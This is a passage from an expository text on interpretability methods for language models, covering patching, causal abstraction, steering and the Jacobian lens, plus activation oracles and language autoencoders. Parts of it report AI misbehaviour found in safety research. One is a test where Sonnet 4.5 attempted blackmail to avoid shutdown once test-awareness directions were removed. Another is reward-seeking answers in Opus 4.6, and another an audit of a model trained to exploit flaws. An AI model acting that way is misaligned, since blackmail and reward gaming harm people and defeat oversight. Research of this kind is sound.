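Probes can do little to answer this objection. Researchers use each probe to find the weighted sum that best matches a property they have already chosen, whereas Duede asks for an interpretation of a large proportion of the network's parts. The neuron descriptions of 2026 come closer to this, because they start from the parts and cover many of them. But most describe the texts that make a neuron fire or the words it promotes, and promoting the word "Texas" isn't enough to make a neuron represent the state.

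## What do interventions show about a vector's meaning?

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the vector while the network runs and watch the output. They can remove part of the vector, add something to it, or replace part of it with the same part from another run.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose the vector is $h$ = (3, 4), another run produced $h'$ = (5, 1) in the same place, and the researchers are interested in the direction $v$ = (1, 0), which has length 1.

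| Intervention | New vector | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, or ablation | $h-(h\cdot v)v$ | (0, 4) |
| Steering | $h+\alpha v$, here with α = 10 | (13, 4) |
| Patching | $h+(h'\cdot v-h\cdot v)v$ | (5, 4) |

Removing a vector's component along $v$ tests whether the network depends on the information there. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Karim Lasri and colleagues, in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Zero may be an unusual value for the component, so researchers often replace it with its average over many inputs instead.

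Steering tests whether adding $\alpha v$ to an activation vector is enough to change the output. Researchers choose α, and a large α can take the activation vector far outside its usual range. Patching partly avoids this because it takes the value along $v$ from a real input. But that value and the rest of the vector can still form a combination that no input produces, as (5, 4) may be here.

### Putting France into a sentence about Italy

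Researchers can also patch a whole vector. To find out where a model stores the country in "The capital of France is", they run that prompt and save the residual stream vector at "France" after some layer. They then run "The capital of Italy is", replace the vector at "Italy" after the same layer with the saved one, and run the remaining layers.

The usual score is based on the difference between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome", which equals the logarithm of the odds between them. Suppose this difference is 6 in the France run and −6 in the Italy run. Replacing the word itself would then change it by 12. If the patched run gives 3, the patch has changed it by 9, or 75% of the possible effect. With invented numbers for the middle layer:

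| Swap at the country's position | "Paris" minus "Rome" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0% |
| Before the first layer | 6 | 100% |
| After a middle layer | 3 | 75% |
| After the last layer | −6 | 0% |

If each country is a single token, two of the results are known in advance. Swapping the vector before the first layer is the same as typing "France", and swapping it after the last layer can't affect the answer, because the model predicts from the vector at "is". The layer at which the effect falls is informative, because by then attention has copied the country to later positions.

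The 0% in the last row means that nothing after that point reads the country from that vector, though the vector may still contain it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives other reasons why patching a single direction may do nothing. The two prompts may have the same value along that direction, as they would if it represented "is a country". The model may also hold the same information elsewhere, or a backup component may take over when the patch disturbs the usual one.

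A second score, the share of prompts on which the model's answer flips, can also hide an effect. If patching a component always removes half of the correct answer's lead, it never flips the answer, but patching three such components together would flip it every time.

### Does the network follow the algorithm?

Patching can also test a claim about a whole computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees, which is to decide whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches.

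A simple algorithm for this sets $B_1$ to whether the first pair matches, sets $B_2$ to whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. A network may give all the right answers without working this way. To find out, researchers change a step in both the algorithm and the network and compare the results.

For two diamonds, a smile and a frown, $B_1$ is true, $B_2$ is false, and the algorithm's answer is "no". Changing $B_1$ to false, its value for a diamond and a square, changes the answer to "yes". If the network implements the algorithm, some part of its activations must play the role of $B_1$. Copying that part from a run with a diamond and a square into the original run should then also change the network's answer to "yes".

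Causal abstraction requires this agreement for every such change. If $i$ is an intervention on the network $N$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

In words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

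The part that plays the role of $B_1$ need not be a neuron or a set of neurons. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, a pair of neurons plays this role. They output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which are equal only when the pictures match. But when Geiger and other colleagues examined a trained network in 2024, no set of neurons played this role. They found the algorithm only after rotating the axes of a layer.

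### Learning what to swap

To find the right rotation, they used a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Take two inputs. Work out what the algorithm would answer to the first if the variable had its value from the second.
3. Run the network on both inputs and copy $k$ dimensions of the second vector $h_s$ into the first vector $h_b$, which gives $h_b + PP^\top(h_s-h_b)$. The columns of $P$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1.
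4. Adjust $P$ by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights alone, until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's.

Researchers then test $P$ on new pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

DAS can find a subspace that nobody would have guessed. But it searches for whatever swap produces the right outputs, so a high score could be due to the search as much as to how the network represents information. Hewitt and Liang raised the same worry about large probes, which can memorize labels instead of reading them from the network's vectors.

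### Any algorithm in any network

DAS normally uses rotations, which assume that each variable has its own linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. One could pass the vectors through any invertible function, swap some of the resulting numbers and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on this function, the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

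- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs give the same vector in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Standard transformers almost always satisfy the second if we ignore rounding, and language models seem to satisfy the third in practice.

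A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can add a step that the circuit doesn't perform. The circuit computes $B_1$, computes the final answer $D$ directly from all four pictures, and outputs $D$. It has no variable for $B_2$, but we can define $B_2$ as "$B_1$ and $D$ are equal", which is true exactly when the second pair matches. Changing $B_2$ while keeping $B_1$ fixed then means flipping $D$. This flips the output, as it would in the algorithm. The circuit therefore passes every test, even though it never compares the second pair separately.

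Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps, using an invertible neural network. They tested a small MLP on a version of the picture task that used lists of numbers instead of pictures. Rotations did well in the early layers but much worse in the third. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it also exceeded 80% in an MLP with random weights.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, and only the two largest models learned the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained versions of all the models. This result goes further than the theorem, because untrained models can't solve the task and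 so don't meet the theorem's last condition.

The search failed for an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from there. Accuracy stayed at around 50% even with the non-linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think the map was too small, so a perfect match can be hard to find even when one exists.

### Two replies

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model's ability improved, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start of training. The linear result therefore looks more like a fact about the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

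The restriction to linear subspaces would miss codes such as the onion representation, which stores several tokens along one line at different scales. This may not matter much in practice, because according to Geiger and colleagues, no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Circles of weekdays aren't counterexamples, because each lies in a plane that a rotation can pick out.

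The other reply is to require that a match generalize. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low, apparently because the maps had learned how to handle particular names.

Geiger and colleagues accept that with unlimited maps every suitable network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map does let someone control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they think a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases, and they put most weight on this. For example, a child who solves the task by comparing each pair should also cope with arrows that point up or down. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right. In one such task, the model has to determine whether a price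 lies between two numbers, and the new version might give the price in Turkish lira.

Generalization seems the more useful requirement, since anyone can test it without assuming a particular kind of encoding. But a linear map can generalize to new inputs and still describe a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

### The dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this can happen, using a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

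We now swap the component along the diagonal between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. With an input of 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the second run's output, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The component along $v$ differs between the runs because of the first unit, but swapping it changes the output through the second. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

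They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model choose the repeated name. The model normally gives the correct name a lead of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. The table shows the average percentage of this lead that each patch removed. At 100% the two names are level, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead.

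| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons of one MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the lead, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. If the direction had carried the order of the names, taking out that part should have made little difference. The matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so it must map at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero.

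Makelov and colleagues also found that patching an MLP along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to its weights, like the edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such an edit could work through a dormant pathway, which would explain why people can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

The two sides disagree about whether this is an illusion. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objected that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later steps ignore, so a result isn't false just because it uses those directions. The three-unit network supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues point out that after a suitable rotation of its hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the working direction and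 the other two become the unread and dormant ones. But they argue that a real model doesn't allow such a rotation, because it would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

### Gender and plural verbs

Sutter, Yao and colleagues avoid this dispute by linking two clearly unrelated directions. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can join it to the direction that controls whether verbs are singular or plural, and swapping along the joint direction makes the model continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The test would suggest that the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb. They call such a result a parasite feature.

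They proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A stricter version of the theorem covers rotations. They also found the false gender rule in Pythia-1b without adding any neurons. To do so, they used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS.

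No one would believe that rule, so the paper's second example is more worrying. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens, and an existing benchmark had proposed that models have a variable for this carry. If Llama 3.1 8B has one, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but using the more flexible map revealed a subspace where the swap worked well.

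With the subspace removed, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1%. One of the subspace's two dimensions separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other moved the answer up or down by ten. The same method could also link the carry to changes of amounts other than ten, which no algorithm for addition would do.

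This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on that subspace for addition. It isn't conclusive because, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result also shows the limits of testing on new inputs, since their maps had worked on sums they weren't trained on. Both directions are real and stable, so a link between them can generalize well even if the network doesn't depend on it.

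### A part with more effect than the whole

Another odd result in the GPT-2 table is that patching one direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues' success case, removed more of the lead than patching the entire vector. Researchers have often taken such scores as a sign that DAS isolates a concept more cleanly. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a patch of the whole vector.

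Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching along one direction $d$ can change the output more than patching the whole vector. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' vectors, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each entry changes the output. For small changes, patching the whole vector has the effect $w\cdot\Delta$, while patching along $d$ has the effect $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole vector, so patching along $d$ can have a larger effect only if the other directions together push the output the opposite way.

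Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (1, 1):

| Patch | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whole vector | 1 |
| (1, 0), the direction in which the runs differ | 1 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between Δ and $w$ | 1.21 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), perpendicular to the halfway direction | −0.21 |

The halfway direction has a larger effect because it moves the vector along the second axis, where the two runs don't differ. If $w$ is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, and it comes from the same arithmetic as the first case.

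DAS usually trains on a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more likely, so it favours directions whose effect is too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this on 90 tasks with fourteen models of up to 32 billion weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one direction of the last vector shifted the model's completion of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review. Training DAS to match the effect of the full replacement removed most of the excess.

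Patching the whole vector involves no learning, so it is a useful baseline for any learned patch. By that standard, the 140.7% in GPT-2 is no better evidence than 123.6% would have been. The MLP direction fails this comparison more clearly, since patching the whole MLP gave −8%.

### Steering against prompting

Steering has a practical use as well as a scientific one, so researchers have compared it with easier ways of controlling a model. *AxBench* (2025) is the best-known comparison. It gives a model ordinary instructions, such as "Write a poem", while a method tries to make it bring in a concept, such as baseball. Another language model rates the result from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

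$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}.$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Steering the model so strongly that it writes only about baseball therefore does little to raise the score.

Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders on this test, and asking the model to mention the concept worked much better than any of the methods that change its activations or weights.

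In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the autoencoders had poor labels. Language models had written the original labels by describing the texts that activated each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents whose activity matched the tags users had given their posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each, from 20 values between 100 and 575. In Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, latents from several forums then scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better.

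The comparison with LoRA slightly favors steering, because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark, which used other concepts, and the new labels were simple enough that prompting improved with them too. But simple labels can't explain all of steering's improvement, because steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept alone. The result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an autoencoder has a good latent for every concept a user might want.

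In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found steering directions without an autoencoder. They looked for small groups of neurons that are active together and added up those neurons' output vectors. To test each feature, they steered models from the opening "I think that" at seven strengths in both directions, with eight completions for each setting, or 112 in total. These directions steered better than autoencoder latents and than the difference between the average vectors of two classes, which is a simple but strong method.

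Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a kind of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research, where it can confirm what a latent means. Their results support the labels, since latents chosen only for matching a tag also tended to push the output towards the tag's topic, which a random direction wouldn't do.

However, a successful push shows only that later layers respond to a direction, not that the network uses it on ordinary inputs. In the three-unit network, adding 1 to the second unit always raises the output by 2, but the unit is zero for every input. To find out whether the network normally uses a steering direction, researchers also have to check that activations on ordinary inputs vary along it and that removing this variation changes the output.

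## Can a vector be translated into words?

A researcher has to guess what a vector might contain before training a probe or planning a swap. Turning the vector into words and reading them would be more convenient. A language model's last step does something similar when it turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that last step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. In the toy transformer's table of next words, the scores "before the layer" came from applying the logit lens to the starting row for "hot".

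The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This is roughly true near the end of a network, where only a few layers have yet to add to the vector. In earlier layers, much of the information is not yet in a form that the readout can use, and later layers have to convert it. After attention, the toy model's last row is (0.16, 2.26, 1.42, 0). The second entry holds what attention copied from "drank", which the MLP neuron then uses to favour "tea". But the readout for "tea" doesn't use that entry, so the logit lens gives "tea" and "weather" the same score, 1.42.

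*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the logit lens useful but often brittle. The paper's replacement, the tuned lens, uses a linear map and an offset for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how each layer relates to the output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, works as follows:

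1. Run a text through the model and pick a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$.
2. Work out how a small change to each entry of the vector there would change each entry of the final-layer vectors, at the same position and at every later one. The table of these effects is the Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the matrices over all positions and over 1,000 texts.
4. Multiply any vector from that layer by the average matrix, then apply the model's usual readout.

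In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ contains the readout weights of every token and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

In the toy model, raising the second or third entry by 1 raises the fourth by 2, but only when the MLP neuron is active. If the neuron is active at half of all positions, the average increase is 1. Including this average changes the readout weights for "tea" from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 2, 1), and its score becomes 5.10, against 1.42 for "weather". "Tea" now correctly ranks above "weather", but its score is higher than the true score after the MLP, 2.78, because a single linear map can't include the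 neuron's threshold.

The Jacobian for one text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model is using that concept in that text. Averaging over many contexts keeps what they have in common. The resulting words are ones that the vector makes the model more likely to say at some point, not necessarily next.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a question that requires thinking of Mars before answering "red", the J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the network. The tuned lens produced "red" from about a third of the way through and skipped the earlier steps, as one might expect from a method trained to match the final answer. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered them most often, even though it was the worst of the three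 at predicting the next token.

### A space made of cones

Each token has its own lens vector in each layer, a row of $W_UJ_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of lens vectors can produce any activation. The subspace they span is therefore the whole space, and being in it doesn't distinguish one activation from another.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as every point that is a sum of at most $k$ lens vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number. If the lens vectors are the five arrows of the pentagon and $k$ = 1, the J-space is five rays from the origin. This is not a subspace, because a subspace would also contain the reverse of each arrow and the sum of any two neighbouring arrows, and none of these lies on a ray. With larger $k$, each choice of $k$ lens vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is all these cones together.

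The value of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary. In the pentagon, the cones already cover the plane when $k$ = 2. The researchers usually used 25 or fewer, because beyond about that number, adding another lens vector typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would. Measured this way, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

### Turning a spider into an ant

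To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them in an activation. If an activation contains 5 units of the lens vector for "spider" and 1 unit of the one for "ant", the swap changes it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. With the swap it answers 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

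On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

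If many parts of the model can use the same format, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This is good evidence of a shared format for some concepts, but with a success rate of 40% at normal strength, the model may well use other formats too.

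The lens vectors might still be only one of several routes to the same answers. The researchers therefore built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The J-space part of this representation held only about 10 to 15% of its variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

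| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

In a similar test, the model had to name something it had been told to think of. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. This result partly follows from the definition of lens vectors as directions that lead to words. The results in the table are stronger evidence because the model never says the intermediate concept.

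The weights also seem suited to this format. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, but did not amplify the output vectors of single neurons in this way. A small set of attention heads copied lens vectors from one position to others. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model could report it 54% of the time. Switching off these heads reduced that to 9%, but changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

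### Removing the J-space

A swap can work through a dormant pathway, so researchers also need to test what happens when the information is removed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output.

Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, the heaviest version brought its accuracy close to zero. Its performance on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its arithmetic suffered much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

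The same information can be inside or outside the J-space, depending on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared among the top J-lens words, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Likewise, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language the model said a passage was in, but it kept writing in Spanish.

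Removing lens vectors is also useful in safety testing. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Without any removals, its reasoning in 71% of runs stated that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

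### Missing words and noisy layers

Because the J-lens has one vector per token, a concept without a single-token name appears only in part or not at all. For example, "blackmail" appears only as "black". A variant called the template lens makes a vector for a chosen word by averaging the activations at the ends of passages that lead up to it, subtracting the average for other words and whitening the result. It finds concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, but it needs a word list in advance and sometimes skips ahead to the model's final answer, as the tuned lens does.

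Even a complete word list wouldn't solve the binding problem, since "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't say what has eight of what.

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do hold something and the average matrix fails to recover it. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, at least partly supports the second explanation. It changes how errors propagate through the backward calculation of the Jacobian and reports clearer words in early layers, including words for relevant concepts that the J-lens missed.

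In October 2026 Anthropic described a revision called the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. It recovered intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but its output is still a ranked list of single tokens.

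It is less clear which models the method works on. *J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, describes a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens is also worse at predicting the output of larger models, so that result alone doesn't count against it. But the post reports that it also did worse on a task where it should have done better. The matrices came from 30 texts and later 150, although in Sonnet 4.5 as few as ten were enough to beat the logit lens. GPT-2 may be too small to have the structure that the J-lens detects.

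*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from several outside experts invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The others mostly questioned the comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that specialized processes in the brain share information through a common workspace of limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, suspected that the count of 25 active concepts was too high because several tokens can describe one idea. A later test supported this suspicion. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, counting all the middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache also pointed out that the brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops,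 which a single pass through a transformer lacks.

Butlin, Shiller and their co-authors noted that nobody has shown the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Without modules, it isn't clear what "broadcasting" would mean, though many circuits could still read a common format. Whether any of this bears on consciousness in language models is disputed, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take no position.

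*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the J-space at best approximates whatever working space the model has. Anthropic's own results support this, since some autoencoder directions were amplified more strongly than the lens vectors.

### Asking another model

Instead of a list of tokens, one can train a language model to answer questions about a vector. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained a small set of extra weights. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and early in the network the researchers add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

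$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those whose vectors it was given. More recent oracles, such as the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), receive vectors from every layer of the other model.

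An oracle can answer questions well without reporting what the model has worked out. A vector almost always determines the text it came from, so the oracle could recover the text and answer from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave them only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked an oracle for the person's favourite food. The oracle had learned from the original model and had never seen these facts, so recovering the prompt wouldn't help. Oracle training raised accuracy in the open models from about 5% to 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy with oracle training was 35%.

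In another test, models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked at the model's internals. These results show that oracles can report information that isn't in the prompt, but usually fail to.

Activation oracles don't reliably signal when they have failed. Karvonen and colleagues found that they often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the vector. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, which oracles may leave out even when the vector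 contains them.

### Words that must rebuild the vector

An oracle's question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid questions altogether. They train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns a vector $h$ into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces

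$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2.$$

At first, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector. Without this step, some runs rebuilt the vectors well from garbled text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and a penalty helps keep the descriptions readable. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The pair could rebuild 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the vectors after training on the summaries, and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

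Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code shared by the two copies.

When the researchers checked the descriptions' claims about the input text, a substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true.

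In tests where the researchers knew some of what a vector should contain, descriptions generally became more informative with training, though in one case the score rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that read the full text would do well on all these tests, so the tests can't distinguish reporting a vector's contents from inferring them.

Editing a description is a better test. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but told that even numbers earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one token's vector, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description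 of a planned rhyme changed the rhyme about half the time.

Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. Descriptions often indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it hadn't said so. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to make such descriptions rarer, but the same would happen if the verbalizer inferred its answer from the prompt. Steering gives better evidence because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. Pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the descriptions in the expected direction in all six evaluations tried.

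Sometimes the information in a description may come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the vector. In an auditing exercise, researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws described in a fictitious Oxford study, and some descriptions named the study even though the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights already held information about the study, and the vector may have contained only a hint of it. The test with fictional people doesn't have this problem, because its oracle came from a model that had never learned the facts.

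### What a translation leaves out

At about 17 bits per token, a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,500 bits, far fewer than the 65,536 bits of a 4,096-entry vector. Many different vectors must therefore share a description, and someone has to choose which differences to leave out.

Training on reconstruction loss favours descriptions that omit whatever contributes least to the variance, even though it may matter to the model. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance but most of the effect on questions with a hidden step. In principle, a description could reconstruct 90% of the variance and leave out the J-space part entirely. The J-lens instead picks out what the model is disposed to say, and misses anything else the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the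 trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it.

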